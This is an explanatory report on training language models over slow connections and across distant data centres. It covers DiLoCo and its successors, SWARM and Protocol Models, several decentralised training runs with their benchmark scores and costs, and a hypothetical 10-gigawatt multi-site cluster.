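In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a model with 150 million parameters. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and the same amount of text reached 15.30, although its nodes communicated 500 times as often. A single node that made eight times as many updates reached 14.72 with the same compute, but took eight times as long.

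The method also tolerates unreliable connections. When each node had a 50% chance of missing any given synchronisation, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. Nodes could join or leave during the run, and the result depended on the total compute they supplied, not on when they supplied it.

Adding more nodes helped much less. Each node ran the same number of steps in these tests, so 64 nodes used eight times as much compute as eight nodes, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

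### Streaming DiLoCo: sending while training

DiLoCo sends its whole update in one burst, and the nodes stop training until the exchange is complete. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this waiting by sending the model in fragments, usually of three layers each. With 100 inner steps and two fragments, for example, the first synchronises at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. The total traffic stays the same, but for a 24-layer model the peak is an eighth as high.

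Nodes also keep training while a fragment is on its way. When the averaged fragment arrives, each node blends it with its own newer version, for example in equal parts. Delays of up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

The third change is to send each number in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its rough size. The nodes still average the numbers at full precision, and the rounding had no visible effect on the loss.

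With all three changes, a model with a billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with ordinary data parallelism. Training required exchanging 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbps), the paper estimates that training would take 8.75 hours instead of 1,097.

That connection is still about 17 times as fast as the home upload in Epoch AI's example. In simulations, a model with 100 billion parameters needed between 1 and 5 Gbps to keep its chips computing 95% of the time. Most of the training experiments also used only two nodes, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work with hundreds.

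### SparseLoCo: sending under 2% of the numbers

An update shrinks much further if each node sends only its largest numbers. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, dropping the others did more harm than 4-bit rounding. SparseLoCo avoids this problem by having each node save the numbers it doesn't send and add them to later updates (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*).

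After its inner steps, node i has a difference Δᵢ, as in DiLoCo, and a store eᵢ of unsent changes from earlier rounds. It then calculates

aᵢ = βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top-k(aᵢ))

eᵢ ← aᵢ − sᵢ.

Top-k keeps the k largest numbers, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. Q rounds each remaining number to one of four values, which takes 2 bits. The node sends the result, sᵢ, and keeps the rest in its store. All nodes then make the same update:

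θ ← θ − α(s₁ + … + s_R)/R.

With β = 0.95, if a parameter changes by 0.01 every round, its stored value grows from 0.01 to 0.0195, then 0.0285, and approaches 0.2. Small but persistent changes can therefore add up to a value large enough to be among the top k, while random changes mostly cancel out.

The store also does the job of DiLoCo's outer momentum. Removing that momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. But when each node kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of the momentum's entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo does with its store, the loss stayed at 2.76. Combining Top-k with DiLoCo's ordinary outer momentum worked badly, probably because the momentum kept repeating the large changes the nodes had already made.

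In the main comparison, eight nodes trained a model with 512 million parameters and synchronised every 15 steps. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo reached 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending about 3% of the values in each update. When the nodes picked that 3% at random, the loss was 2.98.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters. They divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 12 bits for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096) and 2 bits for its value. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The whole update, with about 17.6 million blocks, is about 2 gigabytes (GB), compared with 288 GB uncompressed. A perfect code would need only 7.4 bits per position, but the team found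 that getting close to this added too much overhead.

The run synchronised every 30 steps. With the same settings, the uploads in Epoch AI's example would take about 220 days in total.

Downloads are a bigger problem, because nodes choose different positions, so each node has to download every other node's update separately. That is about 37 GB a round with 20 nodes, and 2 terabytes with 1,000. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with each node limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. But downloading 37 GB at 500 Mbps takes ten minutes. The figures would be consistent if the limits applied separately to each of a node's eight chips. A central server could add up the updates and send each node only the total, but with enough nodes the total would include changes to most of the parameters, so it would be far less compressed.

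### The cost of adding nodes

If the total amount of text stays the same, adding nodes usually makes the model worse. Each node trains on a smaller share of every batch, so its updates are noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified version of DiLoCo, that several nodes produce more noise than one with the same total batch. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the problem partly to the AdamW optimiser, which scales each parameter's changes according to the size of its recent gradients. Each node has to estimate that size from its own small batches, and averaging the nodes' changes afterwards doesn't undo the resulting errors in scaling.

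Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect at Google. They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter and synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how much DiLoCo raised the loss compared with ordinary data parallelism. The last column gives the extra compute needed to offset the increase with eight nodes, based on how loss fell with compute in the paper's ordinary runs. At that rate, offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more compute.

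| Parameters | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes | Compute needed with 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.3 times |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |

Epoch AI estimates from these experiments that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes raises the compute needed by another factor of 1.5, a network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a data centre. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results gives somewhat higher figures, about 1.6 times as much compute for eight nodes and 9 times as much for 10,000. Both estimates for 10,000 nodes extrapolate to more than a thousand times the largest number of nodes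 tested.

The disadvantage of using eight nodes also shrank steadily as models grew, and curves fitted separately for each number of nodes suggest that it would disappear at around 10 billion parameters. That prediction is shaky, because the same method predicts that four nodes would catch up with ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion they were still 0.3% behind. The two largest models used settings predicted from smaller ones, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap. More encouragingly, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that a later variant with eight nodes matched ordinary training on benchmarks at 2 to 9 billion parameters.

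Newer experiments have used more nodes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) used up to 128 and tested IsoLoCo, a method that combines the nodes' updates differently. The table compares that paper's results and those of Sarfi and colleagues with ordinary training. For SparseLoCo, which was tested with different shares of the numbers sent, the table shows the best result.

| Parameters | Inner steps | Nodes | Loss increase with DiLoCo | Loss increase with the newer method |
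|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 million | 50 | 8 | 4.5% | 3.3% (SparseLoCo) |
| 512 million | 50 | 32 | 8.9% | 7.1% (SparseLoCo) |
| 2 billion | 50 | 16 | 1.3% | 0.9% (SparseLoCo) |
| 178 million | 30 | 128 | 16% | 9.7% (IsoLoCo) |

If loss falls with compute as it did at Google, the 9.7% increase in loss at 128 nodes is equivalent to cutting compute sevenfold, and the 16% increase to cutting it about 25-fold. Epoch AI's rule predicts only a 2.6-fold cut at 128 nodes. This suggests that a sixfold cut at 10,000 nodes is too optimistic for small models. It may be realistic for large ones, since the penalty was much smaller for the model with 2 billion parameters than for the smaller models, but nobody has published a controlled test with both a large model and hundreds of nodes.

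Letting nodes train during the exchange can make the problem worse. *LACCO* (2026) compared several such methods on a model with 134 million parameters. Going from 2 nodes to 16 raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.94 to 3.14. The loss rose to 3.45 with a variant in which each node continues training with its own update before the others arrive. LACCO's method kept the loss within 1% of DiLoCo's at every number of nodes.

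Findings also differ on how long large models can train between synchronisations. Charles and colleagues found that waiting longer did less harm to larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the opposite. Taking 1,000 inner steps between synchronisations made little difference at 160 million parameters but did noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The 160-million-parameter model trained on different text from the 600-million-parameter one, so size may not be the only reason.

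The evidence so far favours networks of a few dozen powerful nodes over thousands of weak ones. With the same total hardware, each node in a smaller network processes a larger batch and downloads fewer updates.

### Splitting the model between nodes

Data parallelism excludes most home computers because each node has to hold the whole model. During training, a parameter typically takes up 12 bytes, 4 for its value and 8 for the data AdamW keeps about it. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs about 860 GB of memory, far more than any home graphics card has. DiLoCo needs another two thirds as much for the shared parameters and the momentum, although a node can keep those in ordinary computer memory until it needs them.

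Pipeline parallelism gives each node only some of the layers. The first node runs its layers on a piece of text and sends the results, called activations, to the next node, which runs its layers on them. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the chain so that each node can adjust its parameters. To keep all the nodes busy, the chain processes several pieces of text at once, each at a different point. If 80 nodes each held one of the 80 layers in Covenant-72B, each would need only about 11 GB for its parameters and AdamW's records, plus some working memory.

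Nodes in a pipeline communicate constantly, but the amount of data they send depends on the size of the activations rather than the number of parameters. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) argues that this gives larger models an advantage. For each token, a node sends one number for every unit of the model's width, so doubling the width doubles the traffic. It also roughly quadruples the computation, because a layer's parameters form grids that grow in both dimensions. The chips therefore spend a larger share of their time computing instead of waiting for data.

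The team measured this on servers with V100 chips and 500 Mbps connections. The chips were busy 18% of the time with layers the size of those in BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's. A delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, cut these figures to 3% and 60%.

Faster chips need faster connections. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about 14 microseconds per token to process one layer of Covenant-72B. For each token, it would have to send 8,192 activations forwards and as many gradients back, which at 16 bits per number requires an upload speed of almost 20 Gbps. By comparison, SparseLoCo's 2 GB every 20 minutes averages 13 Mbps. Pipeline parallelism solves the memory problem but needs heavy compression, unless the nodes have slow chips or hold many layers each.

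### SWARM, Protocol Models and ResBM

In a simple pipeline, one slow node delays all the others and one failure stops the run. In SWARM, several nodes hold the same layers, and each piece of text takes whatever route is available. A node that works twice as fast receives twice as much text. If a node disconnects, the one before it sends the work to another with the same layers. Every few minutes, nodes move from the least busy part of the model to the busiest, downloading the parameters they need from their new neighbours. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, moving nodes this way kept the network at 96% of its best possible speed, compared with 83% without it.

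Ryabinin and colleagues tested SWARM on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. They reduced traffic by sending numbers in 8 bits and by using the same parameters for all 16 layers in each of the model's three parts. Because of this sharing, the model had only a billion parameters but needed as much computation as one with 13 billion. It learned about as well as the same model did with ordinary data parallelism on 128 A100 chips. With shared layers, the cheap machines reached 92% of the speed they would have had with a perfect network, compared with 46% for an ordinary Transformer.

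Compressing activations is harder than compressing DiLoCo's updates. A node in SparseLoCo can save an unsent change for the next round, but the next layer in a pipeline needs the activations immediately. Any error also passes through later layers and can grow.

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) solves this by changing the model. The method, also known as Protocol Models, restricts what the layers pass to each other to a small set of directions that every node knows. If the width is 4,096 and the activations use only 41 directions, a node can send 41 numbers per token and the receiver can reconstruct all 4,096 values exactly. Gradients can be compressed the same way on the backward pass. The paper reports up to a hundredfold compression with no loss in training quality, and reports that models with billions of parameters trained as well over 80 Mbps connections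 as in a data centre at 100 Gbps.

For the H100 in the example above, hundredfold compression would reduce the required upload speed to about 200 Mbps. A home graphics card with a third of the H100's useful speed would need about 65 Mbps, close to the speed of the home connection in Epoch AI's example.

*ResBM* (2026) proposes the residual bottleneck model, another design for pipelines over slow connections. A bottleneck is a narrow layer that compresses activations into fewer numbers, so there is less data to send.

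*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes decentralised pipeline training as now "well established" and notes that a public run has used the method from *Subspace Networks*. Pipelines don't remove the need for data parallelism. Nodes that hold the same layers still have to average their updates, but each exchange covers only those layers, and DiLoCo's or SparseLoCo's methods can make it smaller.

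### Reinforcement learning with slightly old models

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at problems for a program to score, and this needs very little communication. A node that only generates attempts sends back text rather than gradients, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up only tens of kilobytes.

Each node needs an up-to-date copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters is 64 GB, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbps. If every node had to wait for the new version after each training step, most would be idle most of the time.

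Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets nodes keep generating attempts with an old copy of the model while they download the new one. According to Epoch AI, the copy is often two to five training steps out of date. This usually does little harm because a few steps change the model only slightly, so the old copy makes much the same mistakes as the new one. A very old copy would be less useful, since the current model would no longer make many of its mistakes. The training machines also have to run each attempt through the current model before training on it, which adds some computation.

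Generating attempts takes more chip time than learning from them. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the parameters from memory for each one, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. The developer can increase generation's share of the compute further by discarding problems on which every attempt gets the same score, because those don't show which attempts were better. The company Prime Intellect did this in INTELLECT-2, where the scattered machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that trained the model.

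Reinforcement learning probably used half of Grok 4's training compute. If another run had the same split, and four fifths of the reinforcement learning compute went into generating attempts, that generation would be 40% of the run, and scattered machines could do it. The other 60% would still need a data centre or the methods for slow connections. Each node generating attempts also needs enough memory to hold the whole model, unless several nodes split the model between them in a pipeline, as they did when Prime Intellect generated training data for its SYNTHETIC-2 project.

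## What have decentralised training runs achieved?

The largest decentralised training run so far, Covenant-72B, used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. On several tests, the resulting model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

The table lists the main pretraining runs, with compute from the rule C = 6ND.

| Run and developer | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
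|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved groups with up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved groups |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s, up to 20 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus 44 of Pluralis's own |
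| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented A100s |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B. It was trained on one token for every 90 parameters, whereas the Chinchilla ratio is 20 tokens for every parameter, so its training had barely begun. Cruz's *Orion-100B* presents the run as a test of the system. Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days because of the cost. At the same speed, training on as much text as Covenant-72B would have taken five and a half years. DiLoCoX-107B, a 2025 experiment with a slightly larger model, was also mainly a demonstration of speed. Its developers reported training 357 times faster than with ordinary data parallelism over the same 1 Gbps connections.

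INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps between synchronisations. In a statement quoted in the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release*, Prime Intellect called the run a tenfold scale-up of its earlier research and said its eventual goal was open-source AGI. Epoch AI estimates from the developers' reported test results that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and used a similar amount of compute. This suggests that the slow connections did little harm, but one comparison with a programming model is weak evidence.

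In Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes generated attempts for reinforcement learning. The run started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, so most of the model's ability came from earlier training in data centres. Epoch AI described INTELLECT-2 in December 2025 as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run to date. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster instead.

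### How good are the models?

Lidin and colleagues tested three of the decentralised models and two centrally trained ones in the same way. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
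| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
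| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ |

Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU and ARC-Easy, came within a point of it on ARC-Challenge and PIQA, and was four to five points behind on the other three tests. Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on every test despite using almost five times the compute. Its MMLU score is no better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Lidin and colleagues describe Consilience as an ongoing run, so a later version might do better.

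After fine-tuning on conversations and worked examples, Covenant-72B followed instructions better than the chat versions of both centralised models and scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems. But it solved 64% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, against 79% for K2's chat version. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 55% against 70% for K2's chat version.

These comparisons aren't controlled, because the models differ in their training text, how they split it into tokens, and how long they trained. The last stage of Covenant-72B's pretraining used 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, about 27% of it instructions and their answers. Lidin and colleagues found that this stage improved results on the more complex tests and slightly worsened some of the simpler ones. They attribute most of the differences from the centralised models to data and training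 recipes rather than slow connections. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a centralised run with the same recipe.

Covenant-72B used little more than half the compute of Llama 2 70B, but it benefited from about two more years of progress in methods and data. If training efficiency improved 1.57 times a year, a centralised run could have matched Llama 2 70B with about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the time Covenant-72B started training. At 2.8 times a year, it would have needed about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B therefore used about 1.4 to 4.4 times as much compute as a centralised run of its time would have needed for similar scores. This estimate is rough because the yearly rates are averages that may not hold for these tests.

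### Whose machines were they?

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for work on AI. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous people on home internet connections. But each participant needed at least eight B200s, the successors to the H100, which together rent for about $50 an hour according to Cruz. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

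Anyone with the hardware could join, so the network needed a way to detect bad work. Its system, Gauntlet, tests a sample of the updates by measuring how much each lowers the model's loss on a small batch of text. It also checks whether an update helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on random text. If it helps less, the participant may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. Gauntlet adjusts the size of each update so that no single participant can dominate the average. In a typical round, 24 participants submitted updates and the network used 17 of them. The surplus let the network quickly replace anyone who dropped out.

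Participants in Pluralis-8B needed much less hardware. Because the run used pipeline parallelism, one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 outside machines took part over 40 days, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in total. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and then recovered without intervention.

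About 55% of the outside machines used RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer has, so many were probably servers. Pluralis supplied much of the hardware itself. Its 44 machines included all those that ran the first and last parts of the model, which together held 12 of the 32 layers. If all 44 were equally fast, they provided about 56% of the run's total hardware speed. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the participants' parameters, because an unreliable machine in that role could have disrupted the others. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run wasn't fully decentralised.

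The run received 3.3 million requests to join, but they came from only 612 internet addresses. Most were repeated attempts made while all 60 outside places were full. Of those addresses, 208 joined at least once. On a typical day, requests came from tens of addresses.

Pluralis-8B reached a training loss of 2.41. A centralised run with the same compressed design had a slightly lower loss over the 27,000 steps it lasted. The difference measures the harm from unreliable machines and missed synchronisations, but not from the compression, because both runs used it. Pluralis-8B stopped after 60,000 of the 154,900 steps in its learning-rate schedule. Training normally makes smaller adjustments towards the end of such a schedule, which lowers the loss further, so finishing it would probably have produced a better model.

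### How efficiently did the runs use their chips?

Covenant-72B's participants spent 94.5% of their time training and the rest communicating. For INTELLECT-1, the training share was about 82%, although it synchronised less often and had a much smaller model. These percentages measure how much of the time the chips were working, but not how much of their processing power went into useful training.

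We can estimate utilisation for Covenant-72B. In each round, a participant processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or 11.8 million tokens in total. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Eight B200s have a combined peak of about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so utilisation was about 24% during training and 22% including communication.

Orion-100B averaged 30.8% during training, but it spent 22 minutes synchronising after every 100 minutes of training, which lowers the overall average to about 25%. Cruz expects that synchronising a tenth as often would almost eliminate this loss without making the model worse, but hasn't tested this on a model of this size.

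Pluralis-8B's overall utilisation was 24.2%. Pluralis's own machines at the two ends of the pipeline reached 36–39%, about the same as in a large data centre, while the middle sections, where outsiders supplied most of the machines, reached only 19–22%. Avraham and colleagues put extra machines in those sections so that machines leaving wouldn't slow the whole pipeline. For each unit of peak chip speed, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable model on H100s in a data centre.

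Covenant-72B's network had an average of 16.9 participants and did about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. At that speed, the whole run would have taken about 81 days. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate of the network's speed is 9 × 10¹⁷, but at that rate the run would have taken only six days. Covenant-72B began training on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, and its developers announced the result almost six months later, on 10 March 2026. The network must therefore have run more slowly, or stopped, for much of that time. Participation was lower than planned, so Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule, and the run ended a little short of its target of 1.2 trillion tokens.

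### Is decentralised training cheaper?

Cruz argues that Orion-100B makes the first "economically compelling case" for training large models this way. Macrocosmos built the system and runs it on Bittensor, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Taking part in the Orion-100B run costs less per hour than taking part in Covenant. The 16 A100s that hold one copy of the model can cost as little as $20 an hour in total, against $50 for a Covenant participant's eight B200s, and a person with a single A100 can join for $1.25 an hour. But the B200s are much faster, so hourly prices don't show which run gets more training per dollar.

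At these prices, Orion-100B got about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per dollar. Covenant-72B got 2.9 × 10¹⁷, or 2.0 × 10¹⁷ if we include the cost of participants whose updates it didn't use. Neither is clearly cheaper. A large company with its own data centre pays just under $3 billion for 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is more than ten times as much as either run got. Part of that advantage comes from newer hardware and 8-bit arithmetic, and the company also avoids paying a cloud provider's profit.

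A comparison with the same chips in a single data centre is fairer to Orion-100B. Cruz estimates that it trained at about 65% of the speed of such a cluster. Including the time spent synchronising, the figure is about 53%, so scattered A100s would have to cost roughly half as much as those in a cluster to break even. Cruz hopes to reach that price by using machines that cloud providers sell at discounts of up to 90% but can take back at short notice. Orion-100B didn't use such machines, and frequent interruptions would probably slow training.

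### The trillion-parameter run

The team behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor a month after announcing the model. The team's founder, Samuel Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising central control over a supposedly decentralised network, and sold about $10 million of TAO, the network's cryptocurrency. TAO lost at least a fifth of its value within 12 hours, according to BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure. Other participants used the team's public code to restart its projects, but the network had lost its most experienced developers.

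Steeves replaced the training project with a new one, Teutonic, and said, "We are going to train 1 Trillion", as quoted in TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. The plan was to start training the trillion-parameter model in the second half of May 2026. There seems to be no public record of a completed run of that size. In August, Teutonic released a model with 8.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the planned size.

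That model, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, came from a competition. Each participant worked alone to improve the current best model, using any data and hardware. A challenger replaced the champion only if it predicted a set of test passages measurably better. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 contests held over 70 days. Participants never had to synchronise, so slow connections hardly mattered. But they couldn't pool their hardware for a larger run, and the work behind more than 90% of the challenges never reached the model.

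Teutonic-I's reported scores are surprisingly good, but nobody has independently reproduced them. It got 75.3% on MMLU, against 67.1% for Covenant-72B, and beat that much larger model on 10 of 11 tests. The developers haven't identified the training data, so the model may have seen the test questions, and participants could also have trained it on answers from stronger models. The developers also haven't given the number of training tokens, so we can't estimate the compute with 6ND or tell how much of the improvement came from better data.

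### Did the growth continue in 2026?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. That was four times the yearly growth rate of frontier runs, but from a very small base. The largest decentralised runs of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the starting point was at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly 40 minutes of work for one H100. Early projects could grow quickly by attracting a few dozen volunteers. In one 2021 project, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models*, volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to complete a run that would have taken a server with eight V100s more than three months.

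Covenant-72B, the largest run of 2026, fell far short of that growth rate. It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, only 1.6 times as much as Consilience's 2.9 × 10²³, whereas another 20-fold increase would have required about 6 × 10²⁴. Much of its training also took place in 2025. If Epoch AI's upper figure for 2025 is right, the record didn't rise at all in 2026. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier.

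A single large run could change this picture, because there are so few to measure. But the runs after Covenant-72B were smaller, for reasons that had little to do with bandwidth. Macrocosmos ran out of budget for Orion-100B, Pluralis limited participation to test its system under difficult conditions, and Bittensor lost the team that had trained its largest model. Marin's centralised 535-billion-parameter model was planned to use about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Open Athena launched that run in September with computing time donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation.

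## Can one company join distant data centres into one run?

Several large companies already use multi-site training, in which a company trains one model across several of its own data centres. Their sites have mostly been close together. The main reason to use more distant sites is power, because a company that can afford a 10-gigawatt cluster may not find a single place on the grid that can power it.

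### Short distances first

According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. In 2024, SemiAnalysis described three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, where high-bandwidth fibre was being installed. Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster.

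Meta has published the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since Llama 4. The links between its buildings have a third to an eighth of the bandwidth inside them, so Meta divides the work according to how much communication each part needs. Chips that share a single matrix multiplication stay close together, different layers of the model can sit further apart, and only data parallelism crosses between buildings. Data parallelism tolerates slow links well because training computes the gradients one layer at a time, starting from the last, so the chips can send one layer's gradients while they work on the next. Only 11.3% of the traffic leaves a building.

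Meta's next clusters may span regions more than 200 kilometres apart. Li and colleagues say that power and grid limits prevent a single location from running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in step. That seems too pessimistic, since Colossus 2 already has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, but a larger cluster would run into the same problem. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that link regions.

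### Epoch's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what a much larger version would involve. Its hypothetical cluster uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Many such plants run only when demand peaks, and the largest, in Maryland, produces about 2% of what it could in a year. These particular plants are unlikely to all be available, but they show that the necessary power exists, spread across many sites.

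Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs. At 30% utilisation they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4. Epoch imagines using all of it to pretrain a mixture-of-experts model on 2,000 trillion tokens, four times as much text as the indexed web holds. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active on each token. This is a deliberately hard test, because in practice much of the compute would go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread across data centres.

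The sites use data parallelism and exchange gradients after every batch, as machines in one building would. Whether this works depends on how long a batch takes compared with the exchange.

Epoch estimates that the largest useful batch for this run is 1.1 billion tokens. The run therefore needs 1.8 million batches, and finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each. If each exchange takes less than about 250 milliseconds, the exchanges lengthen the run by at most 5%.

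To make the exchange, the sites form a ring 4,800 kilometres long. Each divides its gradient into 23 parts, which travel round the ring while every site adds its own numbers. The completed sums then travel on to the rest. Two delays matter:

- Light takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre of fibre, so going round the ring takes 24 milliseconds.
- At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. Sending that much at 6 petabits per second (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) takes about 190 milliseconds.

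The total delay is roughly 220 milliseconds, which would add at most five days to the whole run. Sending gradients while the chips are still computing, as Meta does, would hide some of the delay.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but providing it would add little to the cluster's cost. Burying the fibre costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre itself costs $6,700, so the ring would cost $290 million. Switches would add $120 million. The $410 million total is under 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centres, and the computing hardware would cost another $150 billion.

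The batch size is the weakest assumption. Under the rule from Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could use batches of only about 100 million tokens. Epoch's cluster would finish each batch in 0.43 seconds, so a 220-millisecond exchange per batch would make the run about 50% longer unless much of the exchange overlapped with computation. More bandwidth could shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds that the signal needs to go round.

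### Why companies would still build big sites first

Smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid. In the US, requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and power stations for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, but they could find new customers for a smaller load. Norris and colleagues (2025), cited by Epoch AI, estimated that the existing grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres that agreed to cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. A run spread across many sites suits such an agreement because it can shift work away from any site that has to cut its consumption.

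But long links add more places where a run can fail, and engineers have to keep distant machines synchronised. The company also needs permits in several states and skilled workers at each site. A single site is safer if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for scattered sites, whereas a new method that needs constant communication might work only on a single site.

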